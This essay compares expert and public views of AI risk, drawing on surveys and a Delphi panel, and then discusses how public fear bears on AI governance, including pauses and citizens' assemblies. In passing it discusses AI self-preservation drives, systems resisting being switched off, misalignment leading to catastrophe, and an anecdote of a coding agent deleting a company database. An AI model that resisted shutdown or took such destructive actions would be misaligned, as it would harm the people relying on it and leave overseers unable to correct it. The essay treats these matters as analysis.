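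Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) reported in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* that only one earlier study had checked both experts' and lay people's judgments of the size of risks against actual death rates. In that study, a mixed group of 15 experts came closer to the true figures than lay people did. Wright and colleagues then compared insurance underwriters with university students and found that both groups were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood. But students hear about many of the same causes of death as underwriters do. AI researchers may have a bigger advantage over the public, because few people understand how AI systems work.

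The demographic objection applies to AI, since most AI experts are men and men tend to worry less about it. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for Pew Research Center between August and October 2024. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected a positive effect, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' overall figure would have been about 50 percent. The shortage of women therefore explains only 6 or 7 points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public, although differences in age, education or income could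 explain more.

Experts may also disagree too much to provide a standard. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found that toxicologists' views differed from those of lay people and also varied by whether the toxicologists worked in industry, universities or government. The toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health. Neil and colleagues suggested that such disagreements and the limits of the science may fuel controversy as much as public misconceptions do. AI experts' opinions also vary with their employer. In the Pew survey, 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

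### What 272 risk specialists expect by 2030

The most detailed expert estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

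For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. This threshold is far below human extinction, and a cyberattack that cost banks $150 billion and killed nobody would meet it. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

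The experts gave one set of estimates assuming no new safeguards against AI risks and another assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards. They also chose the three risks that concerned them most.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with practical safeguards | Experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
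| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Not in the top five |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Not in the top five |

The other two leading concerns were disinformation (22.1 percent) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 percent). No risk was chosen by much more than a quarter of the experts, so they agreed on a top priority only slightly more than the public does.

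The 21.5 percent figure for dangerous capabilities covers more than loss of control. The category includes AI systems that can deceive people, break into computers, help design weapons or copy themselves, and it counts harm from misuse and accidents as well as misalignment. The estimate of about 17 percent for misalignment is closer to the chance of losing control, but misalignment could also cause harm while people keep control. For example, a misaligned trading system could lose $100 billion and still stop when somebody switched it off.

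These estimates may also be too high. Even with practical safeguards, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, including the risk that AI works less well for some groups of people than for others. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each. Saeri and colleagues add that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. Those tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, 800 million deaths instead of one million, but even their highest figure is only about one-sixtieth of the experts' figure for dangerous capabilities.

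The choice of experts probably matters too. Panelists needed at least two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists staff of national AI safety institutes, corporate risk managers and university researchers among the panel. Some experts nominated themselves, and each estimated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to study a danger and then volunteer for a survey about it may be unusually worried.

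### Controllable tools or uncontrollable agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to explain why experts differ so much in their estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field cites one prominent researcher who puts it at 99 percent and another who puts it at effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academics working on machine learning, who rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

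| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
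| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the others, and the same was true of the last two. Field concluded that experts hold one of two worldviews, seeing AI either as a "controllable tool" or as an "uncontrollable agent". But these correlations don't show that experts divide into two groups. If the same people answered every question, at least 20 percent agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

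Much of the dispute seems to be about control. Academics were almost as likely as safety researchers to expect AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, with averages of 3.35 and 3.71. The two groups disagreed far more about whether people could always turn such a system off. But only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

Field attributes some of the scepticism to unfamiliarity with AI safety research. One of its basic ideas is instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals will tend to adopt the same intermediate goals. A system fetching coffee and one managing a power station both fail if someone switches them off, so both have a reason to avoid it. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of the concept or had only heard the name. Twenty-one percent knew it well or fairly well, though the paper's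 abstract gives the impression that only this share had heard of it at all. Those who knew more about it were less likely to consider catastrophic risks overstated.

That correlation was weak (−0.23), and it could arise because worried people read more about safety. Field also had participants read a short passage about AI and then rate the statements again. Warnings about advanced AI did not significantly change their opinions. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments, although participants could learn only a little of the research from one short passage.

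Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted took part, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. The surveys by Brauner and colleagues and by Pew each reached different kinds of experts from Field's.

| Survey | Experts | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | Specialists in AI risk and governance, 79% from Europe or North America |
| Field | 111 | Mostly academics in machine learning |
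| Brauner and colleagues | 119 | Academic AI researchers, 77 of them from Germany |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,013 | Authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who live in the United States |

None of these surveys is based on a random sample of AI experts, and no complete list of such experts exists. Claims that experts are calmer than the public usually rest on surveys of people who build or study AI in general, and specialists in AI risk may answer differently.

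### Who or what causes the harm

When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, more were concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so. The Delphi panel also leaned toward misuse. Weapons and cyberattacks were its most common concern, and misalignment was outside the top five. But its estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe from the two risks were only about 4 points apart, well within the margin of error. The experts seem to have considered both risks serious and worried somewhat more about misuse.

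Experts also share the public's suspicion of powerful organisations. Concentration of power was the panel's second most common concern. When Field asked about misconceptions, one respondent answered that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI. In the German survey, experts and the public rated what AI might do within ten years, and their ratings of AI that supervises people's private lives were almost the same. On scales from −100 to +100, experts rated its likelihood at 61 and its risk at 65, and the public rated them at 56 and 67.

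Someone may say she fears losing control of AI and mean that companies will use it to watch her. Many experts share that concern, but safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean something else.

### The steps from a capable system to a catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues say that active loss of control requires AI systems to have dangerous capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and enough access to do damage. Brauner and colleagues did not ask about these conditions directly, but several of their scenarios resemble steps toward a catastrophe. The table shows how likely participants considered these scenarios.

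| Within ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| can optimise itself | 58 | 45 |
| can recreate itself | 12 | 21 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |

The two columns are in nearly the same order, but the experts' ratings fall by 134 points from top to bottom and the public's by only 65. The experts expected AI to become more capable but doubted that this would lead to disaster. Someone who thinks of a catastrophe as a chain of events might answer this way, because each additional event makes the whole chain less likely. If three independent events each have a 50 percent chance of happening, the chance that all three happen is 12.5 percent.

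Across all 71 scenarios, the public's average ratings were closer together than the experts'. People with no firm opinion may tick something near the middle, which pulls every average towards zero. The experts' averages are also more spread out partly by chance, because only about 25 experts rated each scenario. The similarity of the public's ratings is therefore not enough to conclude that the public ignores the steps.

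#### Does a dangerous AI need a mind?

Consciousness is not among the conditions that Bengio and colleagues name. A system could resist being switched off without feeling anything, because it could not finish its task once off. Many people still seem to associate consciousness with danger. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about AI that can perceive and feel. Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without subjective experience, and 14 percent disagreed. Among researchers, 46 percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed.

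The researchers were therefore less inclined to link feeling with danger, but nearly half of them did. The two groups differed more clearly on what AI can do without feelings. Most of the public thought a system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but there was no ability on the list that most researchers thought required it. Someone who thinks a machine must have feelings to do a judge's work may also think it must have them to outwit its operators, and may stop worrying about today's systems after deciding that they feel nothing.

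#### What people say when they explain their answers

The members of the Delphi panel also explained in writing how they reached their answers, which ratings alone cannot show. Those who feared misalignment described several ways it could lead to disaster.

One expert expected AI systems to be able, by 2030, to complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. A misaligned system that capable could carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and its developers might not notice the misalignment in time. Another started from a story about a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database during a larger job, and imagined an agent making the same mistake with an aviation agency's passenger records. A third doubted that a single superintelligent system would be the problem within five years, and instead expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as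 profit or user engagement, to cause smaller harms that add up.

Others on the panel rejected the premise. One argued that AI has no goals of its own, so harm comes from the human values built into a model. Because the experts disagree, the phrase "the experts' threat model" is misleading. A member of the public who imagines a power grid failing because its software pursued the wrong target agrees with some of these experts but not others.

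There is much less evidence about the public's own explanations. Brauner and colleagues summarise interviews that Jensen and colleagues (2024) conducted with 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups said that AI reflects the values and biases of its creators. People mentioned a lack of transparency, development for profit and growing inequality, and they widely supported human oversight, especially in health care. These concerns are mostly about who builds AI and for what purpose. The summary includes no explanation from either group of how a system could get out of control. Both groups seem to agree that humans should stay in charge, but this is little evidence that they have the same dangers in mind.

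People could easily pick up that conclusion from the news without the reasoning behind it. Brauner and colleagues also cite Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), who found that news outlets often portray AI as an autonomous, opaque entity beyond human control. A reader who sees many such stories might come to expect a loss of control without learning why a system would resist its operators or how it could get the access it needs.

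Experts, too, sometimes accept a conclusion without knowing the usual argument for it. In Field's survey, 51 percent expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, but 63 percent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the standard reason for expecting them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 percent were in both groups. Some of them may have known the idea by another name or worked it out for themselves.

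Researchers could test the match directly by asking experts and members of the public who expect a loss of control to describe how it would happen. They could then check each answer for the three conditions without knowing which answers came from experts. The answer "It will get smarter than us and decide it doesn't need us" includes a capability and a motive, but not how the system would gain enough access to do harm. If most members of the public who fear losing control gave answers like this, they would share the experts' conclusion and part of their threat model.

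### How likely it is

The German survey shows the clearest disagreement about likelihood. On its original six-point scale, where 1 meant "will not happen" and 6 meant "will happen", the average rating for AI that humans can no longer control was about 2.9 among experts and 4.0 among the public. For AI that destroys humanity, the averages were about 1.6 and 3.0. The rescaled averages were −24 and +18 for loss of control, and −76 and −20 for extinction.

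Across all 71 scenarios, experts gave higher likelihood ratings on average than the public did (25 compared with 13), so the gaps of 42 and 56 points don't simply reflect a greater readiness among the public to say that things will happen. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, even with so few experts. Judging by how widely experts' ratings varied overall, the mean of 25 ratings has a standard error of roughly 13 points, much smaller than either gap.

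The way people use the scale may still exaggerate the difference. The German experts and public were far apart on whether AI will have its own consciousness within ten years (−52 and −11). When Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked Americans for the probability that AI with subjective experience will exist by 2034, the medians were close, at 25 percent for AI researchers and 30 percent for the public. The surveys differed in country and wording, and people may take "consciousness" to mean more than "subjective experience". But people who are unsure about an event may also tick the middle of a scale from "will not happen" to "will happen" even if they think its probability is well below 50 percent. If the German public did this more than the experts did, the real disagreement about losing control is smaller than 42 points.

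The public isn't always more pessimistic than experts. In the Pew survey, 62 percent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, but only 33 percent of the public did. For jobs in general, 64 percent of the public expected losses, compared with 39 percent of experts.

Whether the public overestimates the chance of a catastrophe depends on which experts are right. The public looks alarmed compared with the German academics, who considered extinction within ten years very unlikely. But the German public's slight lean towards expecting a loss of control doesn't look extreme beside the Delphi panel's estimate of about a one-in-six chance that misalignment causes a catastrophe within five years. These answers can't settle the matter, because the panel's catastrophe could be purely financial, a loss of control need not cause a catastrophe, and a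 fear that few experts share may still be correct.

### How bad it would be

Both the public and the experts rated surveillance as a greater risk than uncontrollable AI, and uncontrollable AI as a greater risk than extinction, so the public's ranking may not reflect a misunderstanding.

| Scenario | Risk, experts | Risk, public | Overall value, experts | Overall value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
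| AI supervises our private life | 65 | 67 | −67 | −51 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 44 | 57 | −51 | −46 |
| AI destroys humanity | 31 | 42 | −81 | −43 |

Ignorance of AI therefore cannot explain why extinction had the lowest risk rating of the three. The experts considered extinction extremely unlikely and gave it a low risk rating, but rated it the worst of the three overall. Their answers fit the idea that people partly treat "risk" as likelihood.

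The overall ratings are the better guide to severity, because participants gave them on the assumption that the scenario came true. By this measure, the experts judged extinction much more harshly than the public did. They also rated it as far more useless (−76, compared with the public's −29). Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative than the experts about AI destroying humanity, dividing society or seeing humans as a threat, but their table shows the opposite in all three cases. The sentence in the text is probably a mistake. The table's columns are unlikely to have been swapped, since the public's −43 for extinction matches the figure in their separate article on the public survey.

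The public is unlikely to mind extinction less than experts do. More members of the public than experts may have found the scenario too absurd to rate carefully. If so, the experts' ratings are a better guide to how bad people in either group would consider extinction if they took it seriously.

The two groups nearly agreed about losing control, with overall ratings of −51 and −46. Experts rated it 30 points less bad than extinction, while the public rated both outcomes about equally. With only about 25 experts per scenario, that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, experts see a loss of control as something people might survive or reverse, which is less severe than loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it.

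### What to do about it

Experts and the public agree more about regulation than about how worried to be. In the Pew survey, 51 percent of the public and 15 percent of experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But about 60 percent of the public and 56 percent of experts worried more that the American government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most people in both groups also lacked confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

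The groups were even closer on personal control. Fifty-five percent of the public and 57 percent of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. This is one of the few direct comparisons of experts and the public on any kind of control, and it is good evidence that experts feel the same lack of choice as everyone else. It is no evidence that the public shares safety researchers' fears, because personal control would not prevent the harms those researchers have in mind. For example, letting a patient refuse an automated diagnosis would not stop a misaligned system from attacking the hospital's power supply.

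The public and AI researchers agree less when the remedy is to stop building something. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked both groups whether governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience. Sixty-six percent of researchers opposed a ban, while the public was divided, with 41 percent against and 31 percent in favour. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, but researchers were split almost evenly on this. Both groups supported safeguards, with 85 percent of the public and 68 percent of researchers wanting developers to begin putting them in place. These questions covered only AI with subjective experience, so opinions about bans on other powerful systems could differ.

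The Delphi panel thought that practical safeguards would lower the chance of a catastrophe caused by misalignment from about 17 to 9 percent. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described these safeguards vaguely, so one expert may have pictured better testing and another an international treaty. They did not ask which measures would work, so their results support doing something about misalignment but don't favour any of the policies that pollsters ask the public about.

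The panel assigned most of the responsibility for mitigating AI risk to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable, but gave them at most moderate responsibility. One expert explained that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The Minnesota truck driver made a similar point when he told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI's future.

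## What public fear can justify in AI governance

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down. A government that forced them to would override the companies' plans and delay useful systems for some people, so it would have to justify the decision to both. Risk scholars have argued for decades about whether public fear can be part of such a justification. Some regard fear mainly as an error that experts should correct, and others see it as evidence of what people value.

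### What makes a decision legitimate

A decision or an institution is legitimate if it rightfully binds the people it affects. Public consent doesn't guarantee legitimacy and isn't always required for it. A majority might approve of seizing a minority's homes, but the seizure would still be wrong, while a court can rightfully acquit a defendant whom almost everyone wants in prison. A fair procedure isn't enough either. Twelve neighbours could give a suspected thief a fair hearing, but they would have no right to lock him up. Good results can also come from people with no authority to act. If an AI company secretly adjusted its chatbots to make people exercise more, public health might improve even though nobody had given the company the right to do it.

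Political philosophers disagree about how much consent, procedure and results each contribute to legitimacy. Polls are evidence only of consent. Because most Americans want a slowdown in AI development, a government that orders one can claim public backing, but it must still show that it has the power to do so and that the slowdown would make people safer.

### Expert analysis as a check on fear

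Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm distorts government priorities. Frightened voters press Congress for strict laws, and regulators then spend heavily on removing the last traces of small dangers and neglect larger ones. Breyer described a waste dump in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. Further cleanup to raise this to 245 days would cost about $9.3 million, although the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, to set priorities across risks.

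In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argued that democratic governments should respond to people's "values, not to their blunders". *Misfearing* (Sunstein, 2006) points out that people fear some things that are fairly safe and neglect some serious dangers. Expert analysis could therefore support rules that are stricter or looser than the public wants.

Sunstein prefers cost-benefit analysis. Experts estimate how much harm a rule would prevent, put a price on that harm and compare it with the cost of the rule. In principle, the price reflects the public's values, because it is based on what people pay to avoid danger or demand for accepting it. If workers want an extra $100 a year to take a job with an additional 1 in 100,000 chance of death, each death counts as a loss of $10 million.

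In practice, the two are hard to separate. A worker may accept a dangerous job because she needs the money or doesn't know the odds, so her wage is a poor measure of what she thinks her safety is worth. When researchers ask people directly, some refuse to put a price on safety or name an absurd sum, and analysts usually discard these responses. Fischhoff, in *Risk*, a guide to controversies about hazards, adds that analysts seldom remind readers that they count only total costs and benefits, not who bears or receives them.

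### Values that death counts leave out

Slovic concluded in 1987 that public attitudes to risk contain wisdom as well as error. Lay people may lack information, but they care about things that experts' estimates usually omit, such as whether a risk is fair and whether people chose it.

Even a count of deaths depends on a choice about what matters. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell per ton of coal but rose per miner. A government that wants to produce coal with as little loss of life as possible would call this progress, but a miner's family would not. Both figures are correct, and technical training cannot settle which one should guide policy.

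Sunstein could reply that respecting such values may lead to more deaths. Suppose a government has $100 million and can save one life for every $1 million it spends on road barriers, or one for every $10 million it spends on reactor safety. If it chooses reactor safety because people dread reactor accidents more, it saves 10 people instead of 100. Slovic's argument implies that the public should help decide whether fairness or freedom of choice is worth that many lives, and that experts should not assume it is worth nothing. It does not show that the government's decision is right.

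Ratings of dread are also a poor way of learning what people value. In the Norfolk survey by Marris and colleagues, perceived unfairness was associated with lower acceptability for only four of 13 risks. Someone may fear a technology out of concern about fairness, or equally because they are mistaken about how it works. Officials who want to know what people value would do better to ask them directly.

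### Fear as an expression of worldview

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, challenged Sunstein's division between values and blunders. In what they call his "irrational weigher" model, people try to weigh costs against benefits but do it badly. Under their own theory of cultural cognition, people are instead "cultural evaluators", whose beliefs about danger follow from their idea of a good society. Someone who distrusts big business, for example, may consider factory emissions dangerous partly because she dislikes what factories represent. Experts who dismiss her belief as a mistake would then also be overriding her values.

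Sunstein replied that this process is a product of limited rationality, because people pick up mistaken beliefs from those around them. A belief can express someone's values and still be wrong about the facts. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) maintained that democracy forbids simply dismissing popular fears. They conceded, however, that if they had seemed to demand respect for every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken, they had overstated their case.

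In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan traces a later experiment, *Motivated Numeracy*, to the dispute with Sunstein. Participants had to work out from a table of numbers whether a skin cream helped with a rash or whether gun control reduced crime. People who were better with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On gun control, the same skill helped them much more when the correct answer suited their politics. Better reasoning may therefore leave people just as divided on issues tied to political identity.

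Many risks have not become polarized. For example, Americans with more scientific knowledge are more likely to agree with scientists about artificial sweeteners, whatever their worldview. AI seems to be partly polarized, since American Democrats and Republicans differ over its pace but agree that humans should keep control of it.

Kahan and colleagues also offered an unexpected defence of Sunstein. In a 2005 post on the legal blog Balkinization, Kahan described the dry language of costs and benefits as a stealthy way of avoiding conflict if arguments about risk are really contests over whose way of life the law will endorse. For instance, a critic of capitalism and a defender of traditional professions could both support a rule requiring companies to prove they can shut down their AI systems, without agreeing about what AI is doing to society.

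One way to separate values from errors is to ask what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. A man who wants to ban a chatbot because he thinks it is conscious might change his mind if he learned that it wasn't. His neighbour might want to ban it even after hearing that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, because she thinks nobody should take that chance with other people's lives. Her demand expresses a value, but if she still wanted the ban after learning that the chatbot was harmless, she would need a reason other than safety.

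### Risks that people cannot refuse

A fourth argument does not depend on fear. A company that exposes people to a danger they can't avoid owes them a justification, even if the danger is small and they have never heard of it. A careless pilot, for example, owes the same justification to every passenger, including those who are asleep and feel no fear.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made an argument of this kind in 2003. He proposed that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving can meet this condition. Motorists endanger one another, but most people benefit from roads, and everyone must follow the same traffic laws.

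Under this argument, putting someone at risk requires a good reason, though a tiny risk may need only a modest one. Giving everyone a veto would be absurd, because almost any activity puts someone at a tiny risk. Advanced AI is harder to justify than driving. A farmer who never uses it could still die in a global catastrophe, while the companies that created the danger would have taken most of the profit. The companies could answer that she might benefit from medicines that AI helps to discover. That is reasonable only if the benefits are likely to reach her and the companies have no safer way of providing them.

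### Should companies stop until safety can be evaluated?

All four arguments apply to the proposal to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, until someone can evaluate its safety. Quinnipiac's September poll offered such a stop as an option. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, issued a more specific version in October 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the institute's statement called for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that companies can develop it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

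Sunstein's method requires a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a delay would cost $100 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, the catastrophe would be a $10 trillion loss.

| Chance of catastrophe without a delay | Value of halving it | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 billion | −$95 billion |
| 2% | $100 billion | 0 |
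| 17% | $850 billion | +$750 billion |

The delay is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 2 percent. Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at about 17 percent. Estimates from the forecasting tournaments, which defined catastrophe more strictly, stayed below 1 percent. But the panel also counted purely financial losses as catastrophes, and halving a 17 percent chance of losing $100 billion would be worth only $8.5 billion. Cost-benefit analysis shows which assumptions matter, but it can't establish which are right while experts disagree this much.

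In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which governments should guard against the worst outcomes when nobody can assign probabilities to them, as long as doing so is not too costly and creates no comparable dangers. The principle could support a delay, but only if companies in other countries would not use the time to develop the same systems with fewer precautions.

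Slovic's argument strengthens the case for caution, because an AI catastrophe would be involuntary, probably irreversible, and unfair to people who gained little from the technology. But the same values can also count against delay, since someone with an incurable disease did not choose the illness and may think it unfair to wait. Public fear of surveillance or job losses is a weaker reason to stop AI development, because systems that companies already sell could cause both.

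By Kahan's argument, a government should be wary of a stop that one political camp imposes on the other. In the Politico poll, support for a pause was 14 points higher among Harris voters than among Trump voters, which is a real gap but far from complete polarisation. A requirement to pass independent safety tests might be more likely to survive a change of government than a ban that people associate with one party.

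The consent argument puts the burden of proof on developers, since they create the risk. It would also require a government that ordered a stop to justify it to the patients and businesses the stop would harm. Unlike an appeal to fear, this argument would apply just as much if the public became used to AI and stopped worrying.

The word "until" sets a condition that companies can meet if researchers know which tests a system must pass. If no test can show that a system is safe, the proposal amounts to an indefinite ban. Supporters should therefore say which evidence would end the stop and who would judge it. Widespread fear is a good reason for a government to demand that evidence, but it can't show how dangerous the systems are or whether stopping would help.

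### Combining analysis with deliberation

Somebody still has to decide which dangers to measure and how much evidence is enough. The US National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, at first tried to keep such decisions apart from technical work. Its 1983 "Red Book" popularised a separation between assessing a risk and managing it, according to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018). Under this scheme, scientists identify a hazard, estimate how harm changes with the dose, measure how much of it people encounter, and combine the results. Officials then decide what to do.

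The council later recognised that officials and affected people should also help to define the problem. *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended combining analysis, in which experts use systematic methods to answer factual questions, with deliberation, in which experts, officials and affected people discuss what to study and what the results mean. The two alternate, so a discussion may reveal a danger that the scientists overlooked, and new measurements may show that the participants were worrying about the wrong thing.

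For AI, the public could help decide whether evaluators should test only for mass deaths or also for wrongful denials of medical care. Engineers would then measure how often a model makes such errors or ignores an instruction to stop, and the wider group would use the results to discuss whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This could give people some influence over a technology that few of them can inspect, but a company could also prolong the discussion to postpone regulation. To prevent that, a government would need to set deadlines and say in advance who makes the final decision.

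### What people concluded after deliberating about AI

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford University in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinions often change substantially, and participants can become less divided on complex policies, though not on issues that mainly symbolise group identity.

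This comes close to asking what people would want if they knew the facts. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the result is still hypothetical, because the rest of the public has not deliberated. The participants also choose among options that the organisers wrote.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) held a forum on AI chatbots in several countries. People who had never used a chatbot were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive. After the discussions, gaps like this generally narrowed because both groups moved towards each other.

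In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated about AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it, which is a form of personal control. The organisers worked with companies including Meta and Microsoft, and the forum covered how to deploy agents rather than whether to build more powerful ones. Outside groups checked the briefing materials for balance, but the choice of topic limited what participants could recommend.

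#### A citizens' assembly in Switzerland

A citizens' assembly usually gives its members more time and lets them write their own proposals. In the same month, 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 were willing to attend. The organisers drew the 40 members from these 177, balancing them by characteristics such as age, sex and education.

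Beforehand, 81 percent of survey respondents were concerned about malicious uses of AI, 65 percent about privacy, and 63 percent about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. Respondents could name up to two priorities for Swiss policy. About 68 percent chose data protection, and the published shares imply that roughly 40 percent chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI.

The members called AI a "good servant, bad master" and wanted to limit its power to make decisions on its own. They proposed a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit it, a tax on providers whose systems cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. They also wanted everyone to be free to choose whether to use AI, but they did not propose a pause.

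At the end, 39 members completed another survey, and on average they reported a more favourable view of AI than before. This is weak evidence that fear fades when people learn more, because the assembly had no control group, and EPFL's AI centre organised the event and supplied its main expert. The introductory talk covered AI's history, workings and resource needs, open models, and Swiss projects, so members may have heard little about how a loss of control could happen. They may also have seen no point in asking Switzerland to pause systems that companies build elsewhere.

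A control group would help separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of the news. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on a Colorado AI law, in which the Stanford lab compared 202 participants from across the country with 273 people who did not take part. The law covers software that makes decisions about matters such as housing and health care, so that poll did not address frontier AI either.

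Another group, Project Save the World's inquiry into AI risk, did consider a pause. Its members called a pause ideal but unrealistic for practical and economic reasons, according to Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations*. Members of the Swiss assembly may have made the same judgment about feasibility without writing it down.

#### An assembly for the whole world

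Landemore (2026) argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that an assembly representing the diversity of humanity could slow AI development if it were independent of AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would answer part of the consent argument, because people everywhere are exposed to the risk but few can vote in the countries that regulate the leading companies.

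But the assembly's independence would also be a weakness. A random sample of 1,000 people from around the world would include only about 40 Americans, and the American government would not have to follow the assembly's advice. The assembly could use a fair procedure and represent the affected people well, yet still have no authority to bind a company. Governments could give it some authority by promising in advance to either adopt its recommendations or explain publicly why they won't.

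### How governments invoke human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on a core principle: "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain wants to reach during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

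- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first guardrail concerns operator control, and the next two would give institutions more power over developers. None of them gives ordinary people what the Swiss assembly wanted, a way to refuse an AI system that their employer or hospital uses. A manager's control over an AI system could satisfy the demand that "humans must remain in control," so a worker who hears that phrase could easily think, wrongly, that the compact would protect her from automated management.

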